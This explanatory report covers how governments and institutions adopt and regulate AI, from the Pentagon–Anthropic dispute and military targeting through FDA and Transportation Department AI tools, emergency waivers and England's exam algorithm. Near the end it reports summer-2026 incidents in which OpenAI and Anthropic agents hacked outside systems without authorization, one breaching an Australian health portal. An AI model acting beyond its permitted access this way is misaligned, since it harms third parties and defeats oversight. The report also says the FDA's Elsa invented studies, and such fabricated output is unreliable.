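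Anthropic reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and officials worried the company might try to restrict operations it disliked. The Pentagon asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to adapt its policies but refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical for national defense but that today's models weren't reliable enough to power them.

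On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that AP said is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. He also barred defense contractors from working with Anthropic and allowed up to six months to replace its products.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, and they reached different results on separate designations:

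| Court | First ruling | Later ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in California | March 26: temporarily blocked the government's action | August: found the action unlawful |
| Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | April 8: refused to suspend the designation | September 25: upheld the designation, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing the government. She saw no stated basis for believing the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

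The majority in Washington considered a different rule and didn't think Anthropic's motives mattered. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted the company's "noble intentions". But they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude would block work the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

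The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defense work, but doesn't bar other federal agencies from using it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The Pentagon has a good argument that the government, not its suppliers, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president but have no such power over a software company, and a commander can't renegotiate a usage policy during a battle. NSPM-11 now applies that argument to every supplier. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

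A promise to allow all lawful uses of AI rules out only what the law prohibits. As of April 2026, Congress hadn't legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on the models' reliability. Autonomous weapons are legal, and the Pentagon writes the main rule on them. The promise therefore leaves the Pentagon, which is also the user, to decide much of how AI may be used.

Anthropic's limits had one practical advantage over a directive because the company could build them into the software instead of relying on an official to enforce them. But a single company can't ensure that humans keep making a decision if the Pentagon can buy a similar model from a competitor. Limits that applied to every company would have to come from Congress.

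### What wartime does to human review

The war in Ukraine gives armies strong reasons to remove people from individual strikes. According to CSIS, drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, and hitting a target with one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to attack. An army short of soldiers gains a lot if software can do some of that work.

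Unreliable radio links create another incentive to let drones attack without human approval. Requiring approval slows office work, but it can make a drone useless when jamming, hills or distance cut it off from its pilot.

How far Russia and Ukraine have gone toward autonomous drones is disputed, and CSIS's own account is inconsistent. It first says that nobody has fielded a fully autonomous drone, though Russia has come closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. It describes narrower functions, such as automatic target recognition and help with navigation, as routine in Ukraine. These leave more of the decision to the pilot, so counting all drones with AI would overstate how many choose their own targets.

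In April 2024, the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Lavender, an Israeli system that recommends people as targets, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that the person was male, even though the officers believed the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

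The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't inspect the records that would settle the matter. If the officer's account is right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and the software's output largely determined whom the army considered a target. AP notes that rising civilian deaths increased fears that AI tools had contributed, but the death toll alone isn't enough to determine whether the software, the rules for using it or the commanders' choices were responsible.

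Adm. Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining what to hit. He told a conference that people must first be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", AP reported. That condition is sensible, but commanders may accept weaker evidence that AI meets it when their own troops are dying.

### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons since 2014, and a formal group of experts has worked on them since 2017. By March 2026, international forums still had not agreed on a definition of these weapons. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations that want a ban, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for one.

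The United States doesn't support a ban, arguing that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. In 2023 it issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. The declaration may influence how armies behave, but it isn't a treaty.

The UN talks work by consensus, so countries that expect to benefit from autonomous weapons can block an agreement. Even a ban on weapons that choose targets without human intervention might not cover a system like the one the Israeli officers described, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name has still approved the target.

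## Can regulators keep pace by using AI themselves?

If hospitals, companies and armies adopt AI faster than officials can write rules for it, officials could use AI too, which might speed up rulemaking. But officials who let a chatbot draft the rules may hand over some of their own authority to decide what those rules require.

### The case for adopting early

The fullest argument for faster adoption is *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It argues that the US government will lose the capacity to govern AI if it is slow to adopt the technology.

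Companies that use AI well gain money and experience, which help them use the next system better. Agencies have few technical staff, old computer systems and little reward for trying something risky. If AI progress accelerates, the tools of an agency that stays two years behind will fall further and further short of what companies' tools can do. Companies could then take important actions that regulators don't understand, and an agency without its own experts would have to rely on vendors' advice.

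Vaintrob also expects slow adoption to end in a rush. After a crisis or a change in political priorities, agencies might install AI without testing it properly. By then the systems would probably be more capable, which would make careless deployment more dangerous, and agencies might have fewer companies to buy from. She thinks steady adoption now is safer because agencies would have time to train staff and correct mistakes.

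But she warns that hasty adoption could put unreliable systems in charge of important work, or let whoever controls the software influence the government. Her recommendations include hiring technical staff, testing AI before high-stakes use, and keeping qualified people who can step in when an automated system fails. She would also explore ways to separate decisions about buying AI from decisions about regulating it.

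Some of her evidence is now dated. She wrote four months before the first $1 chatbot deal, and by late 2025 public employees were using AI about as often as private-sector workers. But she is also concerned with deeper changes to how agencies work, which a chatbot subscription doesn't produce.

Critics doubt that regulators lack skill. They argue that officials could already write adequate AI rules if politicians wanted them, and that a government that depends on AI companies' products would be even less willing to restrict those companies. They also point out that her claim that gradual adoption is safer rests on reasoning, not evidence.

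The worry about dependence is serious, and Vaintrob shares it. But a government with no expertise of its own would be dependent too. Much probably depends on what an agency does with its staff when it buys AI. Hiring people who can test the software makes the agency harder to mislead. If it dismisses its experts instead, it is less likely to notice when the software is wrong.

### Four steps in a regulator's work

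A regulator has to find cases that need attention, summarize the evidence, draft a document and decide. Different agencies have started using AI for different steps.

| Use | Steps that moved to AI, at least in part | Who formally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Elsa at the FDA | Summarizing evidence, drafting, finding inspection targets | FDA staff |
| Gemini at the Transportation Department | Drafting rules | Department officials |
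| The 2025 repeal tool | Finding rules to repeal, drafting the repeals | Agency officials |
| Tax audit selection | Finding cases | Tax officials |

### What Elsa does at the FDA

The FDA launched Elsa, a chatbot for its staff, on June 2, 2025. According to *5 Open Questions About FDA's AI-Assisted Review Plans* (Dwyer, Shapiro and Cato, 2025), Elsa's first tasks included summarizing reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, speeding up reviews of clinical trial plans and identifying high-priority inspection targets.

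The claimed time savings are large, but little evidence supports them. Jinzhong Liu, a deputy office director, said AI let him do in minutes tasks that used to take three days, according to the FDA. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the pilot's first reviewer had done two to three days' work in six minutes, according to Fierce Biotech's *Martin Makary outlines AI plans and the broader vision for his term*. Both accounts may describe the same person. Dwyer and colleagues note that the FDA didn't disclose how many products the pilot covered or how it defined success.

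Checking also takes time. If AI summarizes a set of documents in six minutes but a reviewer needs a day to compare the summary with the originals, a task that once took three days now takes about one. That still saves two days, but the six-minute figure leaves out the checking needed before the reviewer can rely on the summary.

The title of RAPS's *FDA says Elsa can't hallucinate, unlikely to ever* suggests that the FDA was initially very confident in the accuracy of its AI tool, Elsa. The next month, three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One of them said that anything they didn't have time to double-check was "unreliable". Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, acknowledged the problem, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*.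 Three employees' accounts can't establish how often Elsa makes mistakes. An expert quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* warned that giving a model documents to consult may reduce its errors but make the remaining ones harder to spot.

By December 2025, more than 70% of FDA staff had chosen to use Elsa, according to the agency's internal data. That figure doesn't show how often they used it or for what. On December 1, the agency gave all employees optional AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with several steps (Mendez 2025, *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees*). The listed uses include product reviews before sale, inspections and "review validation". If staff use similar models to prepare a review and to validate it, the second model may repeat the first one's mistakes.

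A less noticeable change came in May 2026 with Elsa 4.0, when the FDA combined more than 40 data sources in a new platform and began connecting Elsa to it. Staff previously had to choose and upload documents, but now they can ask Elsa to search the agency's records. In *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, Athni (2026) warns that retrieval errors could spread through a review, and that reviewers may lose skills if they work less with the original evidence. Reviewers can check a summary against a document they already have, but they are much less likely to notice when the search has failed to return a document.

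Human reviewers remain responsible for reviews, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's AI-Assisted Review* (2025), and the FDA says experts verify all inputs, analysis and uses of the output. In November 2026 the agency described AI's role in reviews, inspections and investigations as "assistive" and announced two councils to oversee its use, according to National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of "Super Intelligence" in Human Foods Program* (2026). People have therefore kept formal authority, but whether they also hold real authority depends on how carefully they check the AI's work.

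Dwyer and colleagues point out that the FDA asks the same question about software that advises doctors. They add that if companies know a reviewer used AI, it could become an issue when they appeal unfavorable decisions.

### Extra capacity or fewer people?

Athni reports that the government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees two months before Elsa's launch, but began rehiring some in May 2025. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* describes hiring as slow and morale as low.

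These cuts make it hard to tell whether AI has added capacity or replaced people. Suppose a team of ten reviewers loses two, and AI cuts the time per task by 20%. The remaining eight can do as much work as the original ten. Outsiders would see the same number of reviews finished by the same deadlines, and the agency could truthfully report that AI had made its staff more productive. But the team would have no spare time to check the AI's work. To judge the effect, outsiders would need to know how many hours reviewers spend on each application and how many errors they make, before and after the change.

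A records project at the FDA's parent department illustrates how much work it takes to check AI output. The department's AI proposes what to black out before officials release documents to the public. In one test it processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, according to MeriTalk's *HHS Launches Searchable Records Portal, Tests AI for FOIA Reviews*. The department says that human analysts review and approve every suggestion and that the error rate is below 5%. At five seconds per redaction, that review would take about 207 hours, roughly 26 times as long as the software took. An agency that bases staffing on the software's speed will be tempted to let analysts approve suggestions in batches.

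### Drafting rules with Gemini

The Transportation Department has gone further and plans to let AI draft regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted staff to take a rule from idea to finished draft in 30 days, and thought Gemini could produce the first version in 20 minutes. He told colleagues that rules needed to be "good enough", not perfect. According to ProPublica, staff had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule.

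Officials can edit a draft or throw it away, so the department hasn't formally delegated any decision. But a first draft settles many small questions, such as which vehicles the rule covers, what exceptions it allows and which costs the draft mentions. An official who writes the draft herself has to notice these questions, and may discover while writing that the rule won't work. If she edits Gemini's version, she may notice only the choices that look wrong.

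The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, ProPublica reported. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. Interns do draft government documents, and their drafts are safe to use when an experienced lawyer has time to review them.

### Choosing rules to repeal

AI can also help decide which rules to repeal. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency had built a tool to examine about 200,000 federal regulations and find those that the law no longer required. Its developers expected to mark about half for elimination. The tool would also draft much of the paperwork, and staff would review its work. A White House spokesman said officials hadn't approved any single plan.

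The housing department had reportedly used the tool to reach decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. An employee there said it had made several errors, including misreading the law. Deciding what a statute requires often takes legal judgment, so this tool came closer to making the decision itself than Elsa does when it summarizes side effects. Careful review is also unlikely at this scale, since spending only one hour on each of 100,000 rules would take lawyers a combined total of about 50 years of full-time work.

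### Choosing whom to inspect

AI may be most promising for finding cases, because regulators can't inspect everyone. The FDA has begun using AI in its inspections, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *Use Of AI In FDA Inspection Activities*, but research on other agencies provides better evidence of results.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel studied workplace safety inspections that the US government had partly assigned at random. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, and that using machine learning to choose the workplaces could have prevented about twice as many. The machine learning estimate is based on past data, so it doesn't show what would happen once employers learned how the software chose workplaces.

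Tax audits show what can go wrong. In a 2023 study, Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the Internal Revenue Service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The agency doesn't record race, so they inferred it from names and addresses. The automated methods used to select claimants of a tax credit for low earners contributed to the gap, partly because the agency focused on wrongly claimed credits instead of all underpaid tax. The researchers found that selecting these claimants by total underpayment wouldn't have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers.

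Those methods were older and simpler than today's AI, but in both cases somebody has to decide what the software should look for, and that choice can affect people more than any single audit decision. An examiner who carefully reviews each selected return still won't see the returns that the software passed over.

### What administrative law requires

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, let the public comment, respond to significant comments, and explain the final version. Courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", including one the agency hasn't adequately explained.

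Repeals have to meet the same standard. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Transportation Department's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because the department hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags. An agency still has to explain a repeal if an AI tool marked the rule as unnecessary. However, agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", and in April 2025 President Trump told them to use that exception when repealing rules they consider clearly unlawful. If a tool wrongly marks a rule as unlawful, the public may then have no chance to point out the mistake before the repeal.

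None of these requirements specifies who or what must write the explanation. Courts judge the reasons an agency gives, and a chatbot can produce plausible reasons for almost any decision. Some older cases set limits. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning the responsible official must consider the evidence, though assistants may sift and analyze it first. In 2019 the Court found that the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was contrived, and rejected it. A challenger could use both cases against an official who picked an outcome and then asked AI to justify it.

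She would first have to prove that this happened. The Supreme Court held in 1941 that courts generally shouldn't question officials about how they reached a decision, and agencies don't have to disclose every tool they used. Courts haven't settled whether AI-written reasoning can satisfy the law when no official has worked through it. Invented evidence would be easier to attack, since a challenger can look up a cited study and find that it doesn't exist.

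Public comments pose a similar problem. AI can sort a million comments in a day and group those that make the same point, which is useful when most are copies of a form letter. But the most important objection may be in one engineer's letter. If the software groups that letter with the form letters, the agency may never answer the objection, and a court could then send the rule back.

### How much time would AI save?

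AI speeds up only some parts of rulemaking. Suppose a rule takes three years, including six months of drafting. If AI cuts the drafting to one month, the agency saves five months. In the timing model's fast case, this improves the margin from −1.5 years to about −1.1, so the rule still arrives after lock-in. Comments, White House review and lawsuits take up much of the remaining time, and they also give others a chance to find mistakes.

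A careless draft could easily lose more time than it saves. If an agency needs two years to replace a rule struck down in court, raising the chance of losing by about 21 percentage points would, on average, cancel the five months saved. Agencies would probably gain more by using AI to find evidence and sort comments while officials write the reasons themselves. That would be slower than Zerzan's 30 days, but the officials would know the reasons for the rule when they have to defend it.

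## What happens to institutional friction in an emergency?

In an emergency, officials can suspend their own procedures within days, without help from AI. This may let a new technology into institutions that would normally take years to adopt it.

An emergency raises the harm from trusting a bad tool as much as the harm from waiting for a good one. Suppose a hospital wants two months to test software that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. It normally treats 20 patients a month whom the software could help. If the software would save one in 100 of them, waiting for the test results in 0.4 additional deaths on average. In an epidemic that brings 500 such patients a month, the same wait results in ten. But if the software misleads nurses and causes one patient in 100 to die, using it untested for those two months also results in ten additional deaths.

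In an emergency, decision-makers tend to notice only the harm caused by waiting. Reporters can point to patients who died while a promising tool was under review, but when so many are dying anyway, it is hard to identify those who died because a tool was wrong. An official who would normally be blamed for approving a tool too soon now risks blame for approving it too late.

Emergency laws make it easier to act on that pressure. In a declared public health emergency, the US health department can waive many of its own rules, and committees that normally review a new system may see it only after staff have started using it. Armies at war face similar pressure, and Vaintrob expects a crisis to push civilian agencies into rushed adoption too.

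In the timing model, a waiver could carry a sector past its lock-in share within weeks. Lawmakers would then have almost no time to write a rule, so only one that already existed could apply before lock-in. However, the model assumes that adoption never falls, which wasn't true of telehealth during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Medicare's "temporary" telehealth rules

Telehealth is a useful example because the government removed several kinds of friction at once and the results are well documented. It does not delegate decisions to AI, since a doctor on a video call still makes them.

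Before the pandemic, Medicare generally paid for a video visit only if the patient lived in a rural area and took the call from a clinic, hospital or other medical facility. In March 2020 the government let patients take these calls at home, wherever they lived. The health department also relaxed its enforcement of privacy rules for video calls, according to CMS (2021), the federal agency that runs Medicare.

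Samson, Tarazi and colleagues (2021), in *Medicare Beneficiaries’ Use of Telehealth in 2020*, counted about 840,000 telehealth visits in traditional Medicare in 2019 and nearly 52.7 million in 2020, a 63-fold increase. Most patients had these visits at home, which the old rules had rarely allowed. Total visits to clinicians still fell by about 11%, so telehealth made up for only some of the care that people missed.

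The health department's policy research office (ASPE, 2023) attributes the increase both to the waivers and to patients and clinicians avoiding in-person visits as a precaution.

The public health emergency ended in May 2023, but the waivers didn't. Congress has extended them six times:

| Date of decision | Waivers to last until |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | End of the public health emergency |
| March 2022 | 151 days after the emergency |
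| December 2022 | December 31, 2024 |
| December 2024 | March 31, 2025 |
| March 2025 | September 30, 2025 |
| November 2025, after a six-week lapse | January 30, 2026 |
| February 2026, after a lapse of a few days | December 31, 2027 |

The latest extension of Medicare's telehealth waivers retroactively covers the lapse before it, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*. If the waivers run through 2027, these emergency measures will have lasted almost eight years. The same law extended until September 2030 another pandemic program that lets hospitals treat acutely ill patients at home, according to Baker Donelson's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended for Several More Years*.

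People who benefit from a waiver will organize to keep it. ASHA, which represents audiologists and speech-language pathologists, credited the latest extension to "sustained advocacy" by the association and its members (ASHA, 2026). It wants the waiver made permanent, which the pending CONNECT for Health Act would do. This lobbying may well be good for patients, since a video call spares a frail person a long journey. But it can also make a waiver harder to end, because politicians who let it expire would be taking something away from voters.

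Telehealth use fell even though it was still permitted. KFF, a health policy research group, found that nearly 47% of people in traditional Medicare used telehealth in the second quarter of 2020, but under 13% did in the last quarter of 2023. The main payment rules had hardly changed, so the most likely explanation is that people felt safe visiting a doctor again.

Patients could return because the clinics were still there and still had doctors who knew how to examine people in person. A clinic that had replaced its staff during the emergency couldn't have offered that choice.

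### Untested software and remote hearings

Some hospitals did turn to software for help with urgent decisions. Epic had built its Deterioration Index before the pandemic to score how likely a patient is to get worse, using information such as vital signs and laboratory results. Like Epic's sepsis tool, it came with software that hospitals already had. In April 2020, the health news site STAT reported that dozens of American hospitals were using it to predict which COVID-19 patients would become critically ill, while many were still trying to find out whether it worked for those patients.

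Singh and colleagues then tested the index on 392 hospital stays by COVID-19 patients at the University of Michigan. When they set a high threshold, 74% of the patients who reached it later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. But only 39% of all the patients who deteriorated in this way had reached the threshold. A high score was therefore a good reason to reassess a patient, but clinicians could not rely on a lower score to rule out deterioration.

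A much larger test came three years into the index's use on COVID-19 patients. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5 million predictions for 13,737 patients with all kinds of conditions. The index performed acceptably when judged on each prediction separately but poorly when judged over a patient's whole stay. It also did worse for some groups, including American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

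Nobody knows how often doctors changed their decisions because of a score in 2020. The disease was new, so they probably had less knowledge than usual for judging whether a score was right. An emergency can therefore give software more influence when people know least about how well it works.

During the pandemic, courts moved many hearings online but did not change who decided them. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, Texas courts had never held a civil hearing by video before the pandemic, but they held 1.1 million remote civil and criminal proceedings between March 2020 and February 2021. Many state courts still hold routine hearings remotely, which saves people from taking a day off work.

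Federal criminal courts mostly went back to in-person hearings. In March 2020, Congress let them take felony pleas and pass sentences by video, but only if the defendant agreed and the judge found that waiting would seriously harm the interests of justice. That permission expired automatically in May 2023, 30 days after the national emergency ended. Congress didn't renew it, perhaps because fewer people had a strong interest in keeping it than in keeping telehealth.

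### England's exam algorithm

England gave an algorithm authority over exam grades in an emergency and withdrew that authority within four days. The government canceled school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. For larger groups, its algorithm did not use the estimated grades. It used the ranking and the school's results in earlier years, adjusted for the students' own results in previous exams. A strong student at a school with a weak record could therefore lose a grade because of other students' results.

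On August 13, 2020, students received their results for A-levels, the exams that largely determine university places. About 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Students protested, and on August 17 the government and Ofqual decided to give each student the teacher's estimate or the algorithm's grade, whichever was higher.

This happened quickly for several reasons. Hundreds of thousands of students learned their grades on the same morning, and some knew that the decision had lost them a university place. Ofqual had already collected the teachers' estimates, so it had an alternative ready. Ministers and one regulator could also change every grade in the country without the agreement of thousands of separate organizations.

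The only one of these features the Deterioration Index had was an alternative, the doctor's own judgment. A patient it wrongly scored as low-risk would probably never find out, and each hospital had to decide for itself whether to stop using it.

The English case also shows a weakness in the timing model, which measures lock-in by the share of organizations that have delegated a decision. The algorithm covered every larger group in the country from its first day, yet the government could still withdraw it. No school had dismissed its teachers or come to depend on the algorithm. This suggests that losing the alternative is a better sign of lock-in than widespread use.

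The reversal still caused problems. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about a quarter in 2019 to about 38%. Popular universities suddenly had more qualified applicants than places, and some students had to wait a year.

### How quickly can a crisis produce rules?

Emergencies can speed up restraint as well as adoption. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, automated trading systems in the United States reacted to one another. Nearly a trillion dollars of market value disappeared within minutes, according to *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026). Most of that value soon returned.

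Five weeks later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved new circuit breakers. If the price of a large company's stock moved by 10% within five minutes, exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes. Software could still buy and sell without human approval, but the pause gave people time to step in when the software behaved strangely.

The SEC could move fast because it already had authority over a small number of exchanges, and the idea was familiar. Exchanges had adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, but the market hadn't fallen far enough to trigger them in 2010. The new rule was also a pilot, so regulators didn't have to get it right the first time. Starting in 2013, they replaced it with a system that blocks trades outside a moving range of prices. In August 2015 that system caused nearly 1,300 trading halts in one day, some of which made it harder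 to value funds. Exchanges then adjusted the rules, and the SEC made the temporary system permanent in 2019.

The AI security incidents of summer 2026 are a harder test. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had carried out an unauthorized attack during testing, and Anthropic said its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies. An OpenAI agent also broke into a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance program in June. OpenAI said it learned of this only in August and found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

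By early December 2026, governments had responded as follows:

| Government | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States, September 29 | Accord with six companies on internal controls and audits | Voluntary |
| United States, October 16 | Ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation | Voluntary |
| US Congress | Bills on incident reporting, independent evaluation and other safeguards | Not passed |
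| Australia, November 10 | Promise of a regulator, mandatory reporting and penalties | Legislation planned for 2027 |
| European Union, late August | Information requests to more than 30 companies | Made under an existing law |

The American accord is one page long. In it, companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and to have internal teams and outsiders check the controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that a new White House task force called on companies to disclose incidents immediately. The task force has 120 days to report to the president, and its charter reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require companies to notify the government of breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches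 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

In mid-September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Congress had essentially lost its chance to pass anything before the November elections. Democrats won both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewritten bill that would require companies to report more kinds of safety incident, but the bill's Republican co-author hadn't accepted the changes. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, and President Trump opposed anything that could hinder the industry.

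Australia has promised to go further. Its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider criminal penalties. The review suggested a new offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the law needed to "get ahead of" the technology in some cases and catch up with it in others. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that such reporting was still voluntary, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

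Of the governments in the table, only the European Union already had binding rules aimed at the developers of the most advanced models. (Among American states, California has required such developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026.) The EU's duties to assess risks, protect models and report serious incidents had applied since August 2025, although models already on the market got extra time to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including through fines, on August 2, 2026, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Lawmakers had chosen that date long before the companies' disclosures, which came only days earlier. The Commission hasn't announced any violation or fine, so it is too early to say how well enforcement works.

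The incidents have therefore produced promises and voluntary commitments in the United States and Australia, but no new binding rule clearly traceable to them. Four months is a short time for a legislature, and Australia's timetable would be quick if the government keeps to it. Still, the SEC took only five weeks. No US federal agency has comparable authority over AI developers, and no tested remedy is as simple as a five-minute pause.

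These rules would also not affect most decisions in hospitals, courts and agencies. For example, a company that reports every security breach could still sell software that denies insurance claims under a doctor's signature.

### Ending an emergency arrangement

An emergency delegation is most likely to last if the old way of making the decision disappears, the people who benefit are organized, and the people it harms can't see what happened to them. Delegating decisions to AI could easily meet all three conditions. Suppose a state short of caseworkers lets software approve and deny benefits during a recession. The agency saves money, the vendor gains a customer, and a claimant wrongly denied benefits can't compare the decision with what a person would have decided. After three years the agency may have too few trained caseworkers to resume the work.

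Expiry dates help, but the telehealth extensions show how easily legislators can move them. They would be a stronger safeguard if an extension required published evidence about errors, evaluated by an office that doesn't use the software. The agency would also need to keep enough staff to take the work back, or legislators would nearly always extend the waiver.

Institutions that write emergency rules beforehand don't have to invent safeguards during a crisis. The FDA has long had a procedure for allowing unapproved medical products in a declared emergency if they may be effective and their known and potential benefits outweigh the risks. In March 2020 it used the procedure to allow hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some COVID-19 patients. It revoked that permission on June 15 because the evidence no longer supported using the drug. The procedure gave the FDA a clear way to reverse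 a doubtful decision after 11 weeks, though it hadn't prevented the agency from making that decision under pressure.

Hospitals could prepare for AI in the same way. Before the next epidemic, they could decide which untested tools doctors may consult, which decisions those tools may never make, and who can switch them off. They could also record each recommendation alongside what the doctor did and what happened to the patient. Keeping these records would take some staff time during a crisis, but would let a hospital find out within weeks whether a tool was making care worse.

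## What did the rollout of electronic health records lock in?

A government can also speed up a slow sector by paying it. In 2009, Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act (HITECH) as part of an emergency spending package during a recession. The act offered hospitals and doctors money to replace paper charts with electronic health records. By 2013, more than half of hospitals had at least a basic electronic system. Another ten years passed before the government could fine the companies that sell these systems for obstructing the sharing of patients' data.

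### What the government paid for

Medicare began making the payments in 2011, as did Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. To qualify, a hospital needed a system certified to meet federal standards for functions and security. It also had to show "meaningful use" of that system, which regulators defined more strictly over time. Stage 1, from 2011, mostly concerned recording information electronically. Stage 2, from 2014, set stricter requirements, such as having clinicians enter over 60% of medication orders by computer. Stage 3 followed in 2017. From 2015, Medicare also cut its payments to hospitals that did not meet the requirements.

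Everson, Rubin and Friedman (2020), in *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH*, report that 98% of eligible hospitals took part in the federal incentive program and received $21.8 billion, an average of about $3.3 million each. Among eligible office-based providers, 60% took part and received $16.2 billion, an average of about $31,000 per physician. The government also set up 62 regional centers to help with the switch to electronic records, according to *Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption*.

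### How fast did hospitals adopt the systems?

The answer depends on what counts as a record system. The figures below come from ASTP's *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (2016). (ASTP is a former name of the federal office for health technology, now called ONC.)

| Year | Adopted at least a basic system, including clinicians' notes | Possessed a certified system |
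|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9.4% | – |
| 2009 | 12.2% | – |
| 2010 | 15.6% | – |
| 2011 | 27.6% | 71.9% |
| 2012 | 44.4% | 85.2% |
| 2013 | 59.4% | 94.0% |
| 2014 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| 2015 | 83.8% | 96.0% |

A basic system has ten functions, such as medication lists, doctors' notes and viewing test results, and each must work in at least one unit of the hospital. A hospital can count as possessing a certified system if it merely has a legal right to use one. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* reports a rise of 87 percentage points among hospitals since 2008, but its series switches from basic to certified systems in 2014, and the two measures shouldn't be combined into a single trend.

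The well-known starting figure of 9% also understates hospitals' progress, because a hospital with nine of the ten functions counted as having no basic system. Everson and colleagues found that the median hospital already had six functions in 2008, and that 73% of hospitals said they had at least partly introduced electronic records. HITECH therefore sped up a change that most hospitals had already begun.

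The subsidies still sped up adoption a great deal. If adoption had followed a logistic curve at the pace of 2008 to 2010, basic systems would have taken about 15 years to spread from 10% to 90% of hospitals. At the pace of 2010 to 2015, they would have taken about six and a half. The first estimate is rough because it rests on only two years of growth, but the comparison suggests that price was part of what had slowed adoption in American hospitals.

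### How much of the growth did HITECH cause?

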